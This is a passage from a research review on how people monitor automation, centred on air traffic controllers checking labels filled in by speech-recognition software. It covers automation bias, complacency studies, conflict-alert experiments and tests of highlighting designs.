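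In a second experiment, with 88 students, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after the decision and asked what the students had seen. Of the eleven who had accepted a wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the necessary readings. Only one of those five could report the contradictory readings correctly, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid anyway. Three of the other four said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower.

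These numbers are small, and clicking on a reading does not prove that the student looked at it. But the two experiments agree, and they weaken the Vienna trial's proposal to use eye tracking to tell whether a controller has checked a new value. A controller may look at the label without checking the value, just as those students clicked on the readings without noticing the contradiction. The length of the glance might be more informative, since the students who noticed the contradiction slowed down.

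### Expecting to read one's own words

Writers tend to overlook mistakes in their own text, presumably because they know what it is supposed to say. Similarly, a controller who has just said "flight level two hundred" expects to see 200 on the label and may read a 100 as 200, especially at a quick glance. The closest evidence is the three students who remembered a normal nitrogen flow, but their expectation came from the aid, not from anything they had said. Applying their case to controllers is therefore an inference.

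On the other hand, the speaker might be more likely to notice a wrong value, because they know the right one better than anyone else. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the error. A controller who said 250 knots could miss that the software entered 240, but might notice a heading in a field that should have stayed empty, because it matches nothing they remember saying.

A fairly simple experiment could settle whether expectation makes controllers miss wrong entries. Researchers would show the same planted errors to two controllers, one who had spoken the commands and one who had only heard them. If expectation is the cause, the speaker should miss more of the errors that resemble the spoken value. If so, the second controller could take over part of the checking, since many control centers seat two controllers at one position.

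### Why practice alone does not help

Researchers long treated complacency as a problem of monitoring and automation bias as a separate problem of decision-making. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. In their model, a lapse results from the interaction of the person, the situation and the automation. The experiments above include an example of each: a student's attitude to automation, competing tasks, and reliability that never changes.

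Manzey and colleagues describe how such lapses could grow through feedback. Each correct output raises the operator's trust, so the operator checks a little less. If nothing bad follows, the reduced effort reinforces the habit. Experiencing a failure has the opposite effect, and a much stronger one.

Automatic entry may weaken that corrective feedback. The pilot flies the altitude the controller spoke, so a controller who overlooks a wrong altitude in the label usually sees the same uneventful result as one who checks carefully. Controllers can learn to look harder only from the errors they catch or those that cause visible trouble.

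Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. If this holds for controllers, briefing them is unlikely to solve the problem.

The evidence on training is somewhat better. Skitka compared three kinds of instruction in another experiment, with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Students who were told they could verify the aid's instructions followed an average of 3.84 of six wrong ones. Those who were told they must verify them followed 3.31, too small an improvement to distinguish from chance. Those who were also taught about omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, followed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group. The type of instruction didn't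 change how many unannounced events students missed. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside every instruction reduced either kind of error.

Experience of failure had a larger effect in the second spacecraft experiment. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail (20%) accepted its wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 (5%) who had already seen one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The second group gradually regained trust in the aid as it went on working, but they kept checking almost everything. It made no clear difference whether the aid had been right five or twenty times before the final failure.

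People seem to learn to rely on a system that works, and practice with one that fails can teach them to check. But the students in the 1999 experiment encountered a dozen failures and kept following wrong instructions. Feedback may explain the difference. In the spacecraft simulation, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair, so the students learned of their mistake. In the flight simulation, an out-of-range gauge returned to normal by itself after ten seconds, and a student who missed it might never have known. An uncorrected label is more like the gauge, because a controller who misses the error may never learn of it.

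Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can mislead. It suggests a fault in the operator's attitude, which makes training look like the obvious remedy, but several of the mechanisms behind such errors don't involve attitude. For example, a controller can misread 100 as 200 without having decided to trust the software.

### When checking less is the right choice

Controllers can't check everything, and checking a value that is nearly always right leaves them less time for the traffic. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to complacency research on the grounds that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Even an observer who divides attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a reliable system fails. To show complacency, researchers must first work out how often the operator should have checked, and then show that the operator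 checked less often.

A simple calculation shows the logic. Checking an entry pays when

**p × d × L > c**

where p is the chance that the entry is wrong, d the chance that a check reveals the error, L the loss from leaving the error in place, and c the cost of the check. Suppose a check takes one second and always works. With one wrong entry in forty, the controller spends 40 seconds of attention for each error found. If the software improves to one in 400, the price rises to 400 seconds, and a sensible controller may well decide to check only the entries that matter most. If checks reveal only 60% of the errors, the original 40 seconds become 67.

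*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this kind of standard to data from an earlier flight simulation. People with constant, highly reliable automation distributed their attention less efficiently than the others, but they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. In the model, the best checking strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so the formula above, which depends heavily on reliability, is not the only way to define the optimum.

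Other results support the objection. The students in the 1999 experiment responded correctly to 88.7 of 100 events with the aid and 83.7 without it, so relying on it helped on average. In the first spacecraft experiment, students who had the aid checked fewer readings over time, but this looks like efficiency, because they dropped only readings that were useful but not necessary and continued to open about 93% of the necessary ones.

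Two findings are harder to defend as an efficient use of attention. In the 1999 experiment, any attention that students with the aid saved on the gauges did not measurably improve how well they kept their symbol on the target, although that task needed the most constant attention. And the students who opened all the necessary readings and still accepted the wrong diagnosis had already made the effort to check, so the optimal rate of checking cannot explain why they missed the error.

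To separate the two views for controllers, researchers would have to record gaze, put deliberate errors in the labels, and vary the error rate, the stakes and the workload independently. Controllers who ration their checks well would look more often when errors became more frequent or more dangerous, and would catch up on checks in quiet periods. Complacent controllers would keep skipping checks even in quiet periods, and would check a cleared altitude about as often as a minor speed change. If controllers already ration their attention well, urging them to check more would take attention from something more important, so designers should make each check quicker or direct checks to the entries most likely to be wrong. If controllers check too little even when they have time, letting them experience failures and showing them what they missed is more promising.

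## Do air traffic controllers become complacent with automation?

In a simulator, experienced air traffic controllers have done worse with an unreliable aid than with no aid. Other experiments found little or no loss in performance, and in records of real traffic, controllers acted in good time even though about half of their alerts were false. Nearly all of this research concerns conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other, so it applies only indirectly to automatic entries.

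### An early experiment that found little complacency

In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) expected people with a computer aid to depend on it and search less themselves. Working for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), they recruited 40 university students with no training in air traffic control. Each student spent two hours at a console resembling a radar unit, watching 16 aircraft move along two flight paths. A block of text beside each aircraft gave its altitude and speed.

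The students looked for two kinds of event, each lasting 90 seconds. In one, three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, which meant that its equipment had stopped reporting altitude. In the other, two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude, which a student could discover only by comparing the numbers.

Half of the students had an aid that announced pairs of aircraft at the same altitude, and the other 20 had to find every pair without help. The researchers programmed the aid to miss 2 of the 24 pairs, one in the first half hour and one near the end. They warned the students who had it that it would miss a few, and that backing it up was an important part of their task.

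| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| **Conflict the aid missed early on** | | |
| Students who found it | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Average time to find it | 28.2 seconds | 14.1 seconds |
| **Conflict the aid missed near the end** | | |
| Students who found it | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average time to find it | 26.0 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

The two groups found almost the same number of conflicts, 35 of 40 with the aid and 36 of 40 without it. With so few conflicts, a real difference of 10 percentage points could easily have gone undetected, but there is no sign of a large one.

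The detection times are less reassuring, because students with the aid took twice as long, an extra 14 seconds, to find the first conflict it missed. In that time, two jets flying toward each other at 480 knots each come almost four nautical miles closer, and controllers normally keep aircraft at cruising altitude at least five nautical miles apart. By the end of the session, the difference between the groups' times was too small to distinguish from chance, mostly because the students without the aid had become slower.

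But students found the Xs about as quickly at the end of the two hours as at the beginning, and missed none. Thackray and Touchstone concluded that long monitoring mainly makes people worse at detecting events they have to work out. Controllers usually have to work out that an entry is wrong, because flight level 100 looks as normal in a label as flight level 200 does. A tired controller might therefore still spot an odd-looking label at once but overlook a wrong number that looks ordinary.

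Thackray and Touchstone suggested that the students stayed alert because they took their backup role seriously. The two groups gave similar ratings of their effort and attention. The researchers also cautioned that two hours was short, and that a definitive answer might require long field studies with occasional, deliberately introduced failures.

### Experienced controllers with imperfect aids

A later experiment did find the loss that Thackray and Touchstone had expected. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested fully qualified controllers in a simulation of free flight, a concept that gives pilots more say over their own routes. An aid warned the controllers of conflicts. They performed better and had a lighter mental workload with the aid than without it when it was reliable, but when it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting one particular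 conflict than when they worked manually.

Having other tasks may explain why the imperfect aid reduced detection among these controllers but not among the students in the 1989 study. The students had little to do besides look for events, whereas controllers normally have to manage traffic as well. Similarly, people in the flight-simulation experiments on complacency monitored automation poorly only when they had other tasks.

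The amount of automation may also matter. In an experiment reported by General Aviation News (2009), Sethumadhavan trained 72 people to use a simple air traffic control simulator with four levels of automation. When the automation failed, those who had worked with more of it were worse at detecting collisions. Sethumadhavan argued that highly automated systems leave controllers out of the decisions, which makes it hard for them to take back control.

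Controllers may also miss conflicts because they look at a conflict detection tool too much, which is a different problem from complacency. Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, used eye tracking in the field to investigate cases in 2011 and 2012 in which aircraft over Sweden came too close to each other although such a tool was working as designed. They suggested that examining the tool's list of possible conflicts leaves controllers less time to search the traffic. Trusting the tool less would not help a controller with this problem. Lundberg, Svensson and colleagues (2015), in *Human-automation Collaboration Strategies*, also used eye tracking in the field, and measured how much controllers looked at two such tools during their regular competence checks.

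Automatic entry could create a similar trade-off between checking new values and watching the traffic.

### The lumberjack hypothesis

Wickens and his collaborators have proposed that the more of a task automation performs, the more it helps when it is right and the worse people do when it fails. They call this the lumberjack hypothesis, because a taller tree falls harder.

In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) describes two ways a system can be more automated. It can help a person decide and act as well as assess the situation, and it can do a larger share of the work in either case. Wickens combines the two into one scale, called the degree of automation. For example, a basic collision-avoidance aid displays all nearby aircraft, and a more automated one displays only the greatest threat. A still more automated aid suggests that the pilot climb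 or turn left, and the most automated one orders a climb and may even carry it out.

Wickens gives several reasons why people do worse when a high degree of automation fails. They look less at the process it handles, may not understand what it is doing, and may have lost manual skills after years of disuse. They also remember less about actions they didn't perform themselves, which psychologists call the generation effect. He expects people to respond worst to the first failure, when it is a complete surprise. This fits the 1989 experiment, in which the aid's first miss caused a delay and its second caused almost none.

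A meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues supports the hypothesis. Across experiments, higher degrees of automation were associated with better routine performance but worse performance after a failure. They were also associated with lower situation awareness, but Wickens calls this relationship weak and acknowledges that a correlation does not prove lost awareness causes the poor response.

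An experiment from his own group shows this pattern, though with a robotic arm rather than air traffic. Some participants steered the arm by hand, some followed a guidance line on the screen, and some supervised an autopilot that followed the line. After six correct runs, the system used wrong coordinates, so the line led into a table. Participants with the autopilot had the best results on the earlier runs but the worst on this one. The guidance line alone had also improved routine performance, but it did little harm when it was wrong.

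### An aid that resolves one conflict and causes another

Wickens and Trapsilawati, a researcher in Singapore, studied the first failure of a more ambitious tool, a conflict resolution aid. The aid recommends a maneuver, such as a climb, to keep two aircraft apart, and the controller accepts or rejects it. No control center used such an aid when Wickens described the work in 2021. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that there was still no system in operation that automated controllers' decisions.

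According to Wickens, the 48 participants all had some experience of air traffic control. They handled several blocks of simulated traffic with perfect advice from an automated aid. The aid then recommended a maneuver that solved one conflict but sent the aircraft toward a third aircraft. A normal radar display makes the new conflict hard to see because it shows the traffic from above and gives altitudes only as numbers. Half of the participants therefore had a second display with a side view of the traffic.

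Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display*, report that an automated aid improved conflict resolution by 13.7% compared with manual work and reduced workload by 46.4%. Performance fell when the aid first failed, but a display showing the traffic from the side offset 30% of the loss. Participants who had this display also knew more about the traffic when the researchers questioned them.

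Wickens calls the side view a form of transparency, a word that often refers to an explanation of a system's reasoning. He also uses it for a clear view of the data that a system works from, and the experiment tested only this second kind. Participants could see that a climb would lead into another aircraft, but the aid gave no reason for recommending the climb. It is unclear whether an explanation would have helped as much. It might even have made the bad advice more persuasive.

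For automatic entries, the equivalent of the side view would be evidence of what the controller said, such as a short transcript or a recording to replay. A transcript might expose some errors, but it comes from the same software that makes the entries. If that software mistakes "two hundred" for "one hundred", both the transcript and the label will show the wrong number.

An earlier experiment from Singapore looks more favorable to imperfect aids. In *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, 24 participants handled medium or heavy traffic by hand, with a reliable aid, and with an unreliable aid. They did better with the unreliable aid than by hand. In *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability in Air Traffic Control*, Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017) found that novices and professional controllers benefited from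 the aid and the side view, even when the aid was imperfect.

Such results don't contradict a large loss at the first failure, because an average over many conflicts is mostly made up of cases in which the aid was right:

**average success = r × success when the aid is right + (1 − r) × success when it is wrong**

Suppose, as an invented example, that controllers resolve 80% of conflicts by hand, 92% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. If the aid's reliability, r, is five in six, they resolve 85% on average, which is better than working by hand. But when the advice is wrong, they fail two and a half times as often as they would have without it. In this example, an aid with reliability below 71% makes average performance worse than working by hand. Wickens puts the real threshold for conflict detection aids at about 75%.

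In the 24-person experiment, participants trusted the aid less when it was unreliable, but they depended on it just as much. If controllers behave the same way with automatic entries, their trust ratings are a poor guide to how carefully they check, and seeing a few errors might lower their trust without making them check more.

### Does the hypothesis hold for experts?

The Singapore experiment compared one aid with manual work, so it did not test the central claim of the lumberjack hypothesis, which concerns the difference between lower and higher degrees of automation. Wickens acknowledges that the full experiment, which would also include the failure of a simpler aid, "remains to be done."

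Other researchers doubt that the pattern exists outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had expert operators perform realistic process-control tasks in a full-scale simulator and did not find the predicted trade-off.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the simulation and its measures were not suited to testing the hypothesis ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). In their view, finding no effect neither confirms nor refutes the hypothesis. Jamieson and Skraaning remained skeptical in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They saw no reason to disregard results that show no effect, and suspected that any effect in real workplaces is trivially small.

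Both sides have a point. Realistic simulations with experts are expensive and usually small, so they can miss effects of moderate size. But if an effect appears reliably only when students perform simple tasks, designers should hesitate to base a control room's design on it. The experiment by Metzger and Parasuraman suggests that expertise does not entirely remove the problem, since professionals can do worse with an inaccurate aid than by hand. It does not show that the loss grows with the degree of automation.

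*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) examined simulated air traffic control with two aids, one of which did more of the work than the other. The simpler aid could help people when the aid that did more failed, but could make matters worse if it failed too. Using a second piece of software to protect controllers from recognition errors could carry the same risk, particularly if both programs use the same audio.

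It is unclear how high automatic entry ranks on these scales. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) lists ten levels of automation for decisions. At level 5 the computer carries out a suggestion if the human approves, at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human. These levels closely resemble explicit approval, timed acceptance and act-then-undo, respectively. If the lumberjack hypothesis applied directly, controllers would save the most work and catch the fewest errors under act-then-undo.

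But the Council's scale is for grading decisions, and speech recognition software makes no decisions about the traffic. The controller has already chosen the altitude and said it aloud. Because speaking is also an action, the generation effect should still help the controller remember the command. The controller does lose the second step of entering the value by hand, which may have fixed it more firmly in memory, but this loss is probably smaller than that of a person who only watches a computer direct aircraft.

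### Can prompts keep a controller engaged?

Some designers accept that supervising automation makes people passive, so they have tried giving supervisors something to do. In *Situation Awareness Prompts*, Kim, Borst and Mulder (2022) asked eight people at Delft University of Technology to supervise a simulated airspace in which software did all the controlling. Four were staff and four were students. None was a professional controller, but all had taken part in similar studies.

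About every 100 seconds, a window beside the radar screen showed a yes-or-no question, which the participant had 30 seconds to answer. Simpler questions were about facts, such as whether a certain aircraft was a heavy type. Harder ones required participants to think ahead, for example about whether one aircraft needed to overtake another to avoid a further conflict. After either 7 or 29 minutes of supervision, an alarm signalled that the automation had failed, and the participant took over.

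Harder questions reduced the jump in workload when participants took over, particularly after the longer wait. They did not clearly affect how well participants then controlled the traffic. No aircraft came too close to each other in any condition.

We can learn little about unnoticed errors from the experiment, because an alarm alerted participants to the failure. Every condition also included questions, so the results compare harder questions with easier ones but don't show that either kind is better than none. Because the tool was distracting, Kim and colleagues doubted that it would suit a working control room and suggested using it for training.

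*Gamification in Automated Air Traffic Control* (Badea, de Rooij and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Delft experiment in which supervisors guided imaginary aircraft through real traffic that software was controlling. Participants reported better concentration and less boredom, but some found the extra flights distracting. The researchers called for longer studies with professional controllers.

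These remedies address boredom, which is probably not the main problem with automatic entries. A controller who speaks to pilots several times a minute is already engaged with the traffic. Extra questions would distract from the checking they were meant to encourage, unless they were about the labels.

### When controllers have reason to ignore an alert

People can also rely on automation too little. If most alarms are false, an operator may respond slowly to a real one or ignore it. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts were a nuisance in US en route centers, which handle traffic between airports, and 44% in terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports. In en route centers, 91% of warnings about aircraft flying too low were also nuisance alerts.

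Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, checked whether false alerts led controllers to neglect real ones. They examined radar records of 497 conflict alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. At facilities with more false alerts, controllers did not miss true alerts or respond late to them more often, and aircraft did not come too close to each other more often. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

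This is some of the best evidence on controllers' reliance on automation because it comes from controllers handling real traffic outside an experiment. But it covers only five facilities, which may differ in many ways besides their false alerts. Also, a controller who has already seen a conflict doesn't need the alert, so a prompt response doesn't show what would happen if the alert were the only warning.

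The false alert rate can also be far higher than in the United States. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts reviewed 315 short-term conflict alerts issued over 11 months in West African upper airspace and judged 313 of them false. A controller there would have seen about two genuine alerts in a year. Disregarding such a system is close to reasonable, and the remedy is to repair it.

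Controllers who trusted automatic entry too little would retype or reject correct values. There was little sign of this in the Vienna trial, since controllers picked values from menus far less often than the software failed. Too little trust seems a greater risk with warnings about entries, which could be wrong as often as conflict alerts are.

### From missed conflicts to wrong labels

Wrong entries differ from conflicts in several ways, and not all of the differences make them harder to notice. Finding conflicts is central to a controller's job. Controllers train for it for years and keep searching even when a tool is available, as their early responses to alerts show. They have much less reason to search for a wrong speed in a label. If controllers can overlook a conflict because an aid did not flag it, they can surely overlook a small error whose consequences they may never see.

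However, a wrong entry is easier to recognize than a conflict. The controller only has to compare one value with a command spoken a few seconds earlier, whereas finding a conflict requires comparing many aircraft and projecting their paths. The students in the 1989 experiment took 14 to 28 seconds to find a conflict without an announcement, while reading a value takes about a second. The difference is smaller when the software puts the value in another aircraft's label.

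Errors were also more frequent in Vienna than in many of the experiments, which measured the response to a single failure after a long run of correct results, when surprise was greatest. The software in Vienna failed to enter a command correctly about once every two minutes, so controllers were often reminded that it was fallible and should be more alert than participants who met a first failure. But they may have become familiar only with common errors, such as a missing speed, and still be unprepared for a rare one, such as a descent in the wrong label. Better software would make every kind of error rarer, which would bring controllers closer to the conditions in which people did worst.

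Experience probably makes controllers less complacent. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study of British controllers, found that they work safely even though their existing tools are not always dependable. They learn when each tool is reliable and how to work around it when it isn't, partly from experience and partly from colleagues on the same watch. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) also reports that controllers continuously assess how trustworthy their tools are. Students in a laboratory have no time to learn this, so experiments with students may exaggerate how complacent controllers become. With automatic entries, though, a team can learn only from errors that somebody notices, so it may know that the software often gets a certain waypoint wrong but not how often it swaps two similar callsigns.

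Recent experiments still differ from real control rooms in who takes part and how long they work. The 204 participants in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* were undergraduates. In *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, participants worked for three eight-minute periods, one with a high degree of automation, one with a low degree and one with automation that malfunctioned. Controllers' shifts regularly exceed six hours, according to *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a systematic review from 2026.

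The conflict experiments are therefore a reason to expect that controllers will miss some wrong entries, but we can't use them to estimate what share controllers will correct. The long field study that Thackray and Touchstone wanted in 1989 would be easier to do with automatic entries than with conflicts. The software makes mistakes every few minutes, so researchers would not need to stage dangerous situations, and they could use a recording of the radio to find the mistakes that the controller left in place.

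## Does highlighting help controllers notice errors?

Highlighting can get controllers to look at an entry, especially if the highlight moves, but the published experiments have not shown that it makes them correct more errors. Its effect depends a lot on what it marks, which can be a value that has just changed, the aircraft that the software has identified as the one being addressed, or an entry to which the software assigns low confidence.

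### What each kind of highlight can expose

Suppose again that the software enters DLH27V's descent in DLH27B's label. If the display highlights new values, as the Vienna system did in purple, the controller has a reason to look at DLH27B's label, where they expect nothing new. But right and wrong values get the same color, so the controller still has to compare the value with what they said.

If the software picks DLH27B while the controller is talking to DLH27V, a display that highlights the selected aircraft puts a circle around DLH27B. The controller can see the error without reading a number. The circle can also reveal the controller's own slip, such as saying "bravo" instead of "victor". Highlighting doesn't help when the software picks the right aircraft but enters the wrong altitude.

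Highlighting doubtful entries could in principle expose both kinds of error. But it relies on confidence, a score the software calculates for its own output, so it misses any error the software makes with high confidence.

Missing entries are the hardest to highlight because there is no value to color. The software can at least flag speech that it failed to interpret. In a Spanish prototype that Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues describe, a separate window listed each recognized command. If the software couldn't identify the callsign, the window showed "NO_IND" instead, with a transcript. This flag can't appear beside the right aircraft, though, because the software hasn't identified which aircraft that is.

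### A white circle in Madrid

The main test of highlighting the addressed aircraft also used that prototype. The Spanish air navigation service ENAIRE, the technology company Indra and the research center CRIDA tried it in a simulation of Madrid airspace in November 2021. García, Albarrán and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Automatic Flight Callsign Identification on a Controller Working Position*. When a controller or pilot spoke a callsign, a white circle flashed around that aircraft for five seconds. The display could highlight up to five aircraft at once.

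Two experienced controllers took part over two days. They worked three runs each day, one without highlighting and two with it. Because the trial was small, the researchers also ran the software on 449 recordings of real radio traffic from 2019.

The software recognized 84 to 87% of the callsigns that controllers spoke, but only 49 to 67% of those that pilots spoke. It did better with the simulation's pilots, who all had Spanish accents and spoke over a clear line, than with real crews. In the recordings, it recognized every callsign from crews of the Spanish airline Air Nostrum, 29% of those from Emirates crews and none from Aegean crews. A controller who relied on the circle would therefore get the least help with foreign airlines.

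The prototype's strict matching rule prevented any wrong highlights. The software sometimes formed a false callsign from other numbers and letters in a transmission, but the list kept these off the screen. However, the simulation produced 1,139 transmissions. Even if every one had led to a correct highlight, a true error rate of about 1 in 380 could have gone unseen by chance.

The controllers wanted more highlights even if a few were wrong, and results from other systems suggest how many errors they might see. The Vienna software got about one callsign in 165 wrong. At that rate, a controller who makes 300 transmissions an hour would see roughly two wrong highlights in that time. In *Early Callsign Highlighting using Automatic Speech Recognition*, Shetty, Helmke and colleagues report an error rate of 2.8% for Icelandic controllers' speech, or about eight wrong highlights an hour at the same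 pace. Without surveillance data to narrow the choice of aircraft, the error rate was 6.2%.

García and colleagues expected highlighting from the controller's own speech to improve safety by confirming that the controller was addressing the right aircraft. The controllers did not see it as a safety tool, and the researchers rejected the hypothesis. Timing may be part of the reason, because controllers normally begin with the callsign, so they had to wait the full three seconds for the circle and may have finished the instruction by then. They also know which aircraft they mean to address. They thought the circle would be more useful to others, such as a colleague about to take over the position or an instructor watching a trainee.

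They particularly valued highlighting based on pilots' speech, which helps a controller find an aircraft that has just called but has little to do with checking entries. With the software, average workload ratings fell from 9.1 to 7.9 out of 20 and situation awareness ratings rose from 4.0 to 4.4 out of 6, but ratings from two people are weak evidence.

The trial also could not show whether the circle helps controllers notice errors. The software wrote nothing into the labels and never highlighted the wrong aircraft, so there were no errors of either kind to find. The hypothesis was therefore rejected because of two controllers' opinions, not because a measurement showed that controllers missed errors. A missing circle was also a weak sign of an error, since about one in seven of the controllers' own callsigns produced no circle.

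### Color, blinking and motion

A highlight can only help if the controller notices it. In *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*, Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues (2014) tested five notification designs on 30 specialists from the French civil aviation research center. Five of the specialists were controllers, and most of the others were engineers.

The participants guided one aircraft along a route by choosing values from menus, much as a controller updates a label by hand. Occasionally, a notification appeared on another aircraft at least 19 centimeters away on a large screen, and they had to click on that aircraft. Each participant saw eight notifications of each design, for a total of 240 per design. The notifications lasted about 20 seconds on average.

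| Design | Missed | Noticed | Main task, compared with moving chevrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored text | 20 of 240 | 92% | No clear difference |
| Blinking colored text | 21 of 240 | 91% | No clear difference |
| Yellow chevrons moving around the label | 0 of 240 | 100% | – |
| Circles closing in on the aircraft | 0 of 240 | 100% | Worse |
| Rest of the screen darkened, aircraft shaking | 0 of 240 | 100% | Worse |

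Participants also took about three seconds longer to respond to the two text designs. French controllers had worked with both since 1999, using blinking text for warnings of an imminent conflict and static text for minor warnings. In this experiment, the blinking text was no easier to notice than the static text.

Imbert and colleagues preferred the chevrons, which caught everyone's attention without clearly harming performance on the main task. They attribute the chevrons' success to the size of the moving area and its jerky motion. But the chevrons were also yellow, which people see better than red at the edge of vision, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of size, motion and color.

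The Vienna system's purple values most resemble the static text. They probably work well for the aircraft the controller has just addressed, and motion would help most when a value appears in another aircraft's label. The experiment probably underestimates how often a working controller would miss such a value, because participants were told to prioritize notifications and the notifications lasted about twice as long as the purple.

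At the pace of the Vienna trial, animating every new value for five seconds would keep something moving on the screen for up to 63% of the time, and the motion would soon stop being a useful signal. It makes more sense to animate only a small number of suspect entries, if the software can identify them.

### Several changes at once

One transmission can contain several commands, such as a descent, a turn and a new speed, so several values may change together. *Detection of icon appearance and disappearance on a digital situation awareness display* reports an experiment in which people watched a military map for symbols that appeared or disappeared. They detected 79.6% of changes that occurred alone. When three changes occurred together, they detected 69.3% of the changes, but they detected all three only 37% of the time.

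People miss changes even on sparse displays. *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events* (DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues, 2004) tested a naval display with only eight objects of interest. On nearly a third of the trials, participants needed two or more attempts to pick the object that had changed. On 15% of them, they made three wrong choices and then did no better than guessing. A radar screen often has more than eight aircraft, each with several values.

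Detection also depends on when the change happens. Durlach, a psychologist at the US Army Research Institute, found that detection fell below 50% when a symbol changed just as the observer finished another task. An automatic entry often appears at a similar moment, as the controller stops speaking and begins to listen to the pilot's readback.

These experiments measured whether people noticed a change. A controller who notices a new altitude still has to recognize that it is wrong, so these detection rates are better seen as an upper limit on how often controllers would catch errors than as an estimate.

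### Lists of recent changes

A controller who is looking elsewhere will miss a highlight that disappears after a few seconds, but can still check a list of recent changes later. In *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool*, Smallman and St. John (2005) describe two tests of such a list, CHEX (Change History Explicit), which they had developed themselves. CHEX was a table beside the map that showed the time of each change, the aircraft and what had changed. Users could sort the table and select a row to highlight the aircraft on the map.

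In the first test, students monitored aircraft around a warship and reported threatening changes, sometimes catching up after a minute of mental arithmetic. With an ordinary map, they identified only 34% of the critical changes. They had been overconfident, since their confidence ratings fell by 26% after they tried the task. A plain table of changes helped, but adding red circles around the changed aircraft on the map didn't help further. The circles all looked alike and didn't show what had changed. On a crowded map, students identified changes 40% faster with CHEX than with the circles.

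The second test compared CHEX with replaying the missed period at 20 times normal speed. Students detected 60% of significant changes with the ordinary map and did no better with the replay alone. They detected nearly 80% when the replay marked each change, and 100% with CHEX.

Another group reproduced the list and got a very different result. In *Supporting dynamic change detection* (2016), 51 students defended a simulated ship by classifying aircraft, judging how urgent each threat was and firing missiles. They also had to notice when an aircraft turned hostile. Students with the list missed 14.9% of the critical changes and those without it missed 13.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the students with the list more often looked at a changed aircraft, or its row in the list, without registering the change. They also rated the work as more mentally demanding, and more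 hostile aircraft hit their ship.

The researchers then gave 39 other students the same display with only one task, reporting critical changes. This time the list clearly reduced missed changes and workload. The students spent 11.5% of their time looking at it, compared with 2.4% in the first experiment. The list seems to help people who have time to read it.

A controller who is talking to pilots is more like the students who had several tasks. About a quarter of the changes on the students' list were critical, whereas only about one in forty values on a list of automatic entries would be wrong. Such a list could still help a controller who is returning from a break or taking over a position, because catching up is then the main task. Smallman and St. John's tests support that use, but a controller taking over did not speak the earlier commands, so they may not know which entries are wrong.

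### Marking only doubtful entries

At the Vienna software's error rates, 1,000 commands produce about 950 entries, of which 24 are wrong. If the display highlights every entry, about one highlight in forty marks an error. The alternative is to direct the controller to the entries most likely to be wrong.

If the display highlights only low-confidence entries, how much this helps depends on how well low confidence predicts errors. *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025) reports this for nine general-purpose speech recognizers. Each recognizer gives every word a confidence score, and the researchers treated words below a threshold as suspect. Only 41 to 55% of the suspect words were wrong, and the threshold caught 36 to 64% of all wrong words. A system in use would probably do worse, because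 the researchers chose the best threshold for each transcript after comparing the transcript with the correct text.

One of the nine, OpenAI's Whisper, got about 8% of words wrong. Its scores flagged 54% of the wrong words and about 5% of the correct ones. The table applies those two rates to the 950 entries and compares the result with other ways of choosing what to highlight.

| What the display highlights | Highlights | Wrong entries highlighted | Wrong entries not highlighted |
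|---|---|---|---|
| Every entry | 950 | 24 | 0 |
| 60 entries chosen at random | 60 | 1 or 2 | 22 or 23 |
| Doubtful entries, with scores as informative as Whisper's | 60 | 13 | 11 |
| Doubtful entries, with perfect scores | 24 | 24 | 0 |

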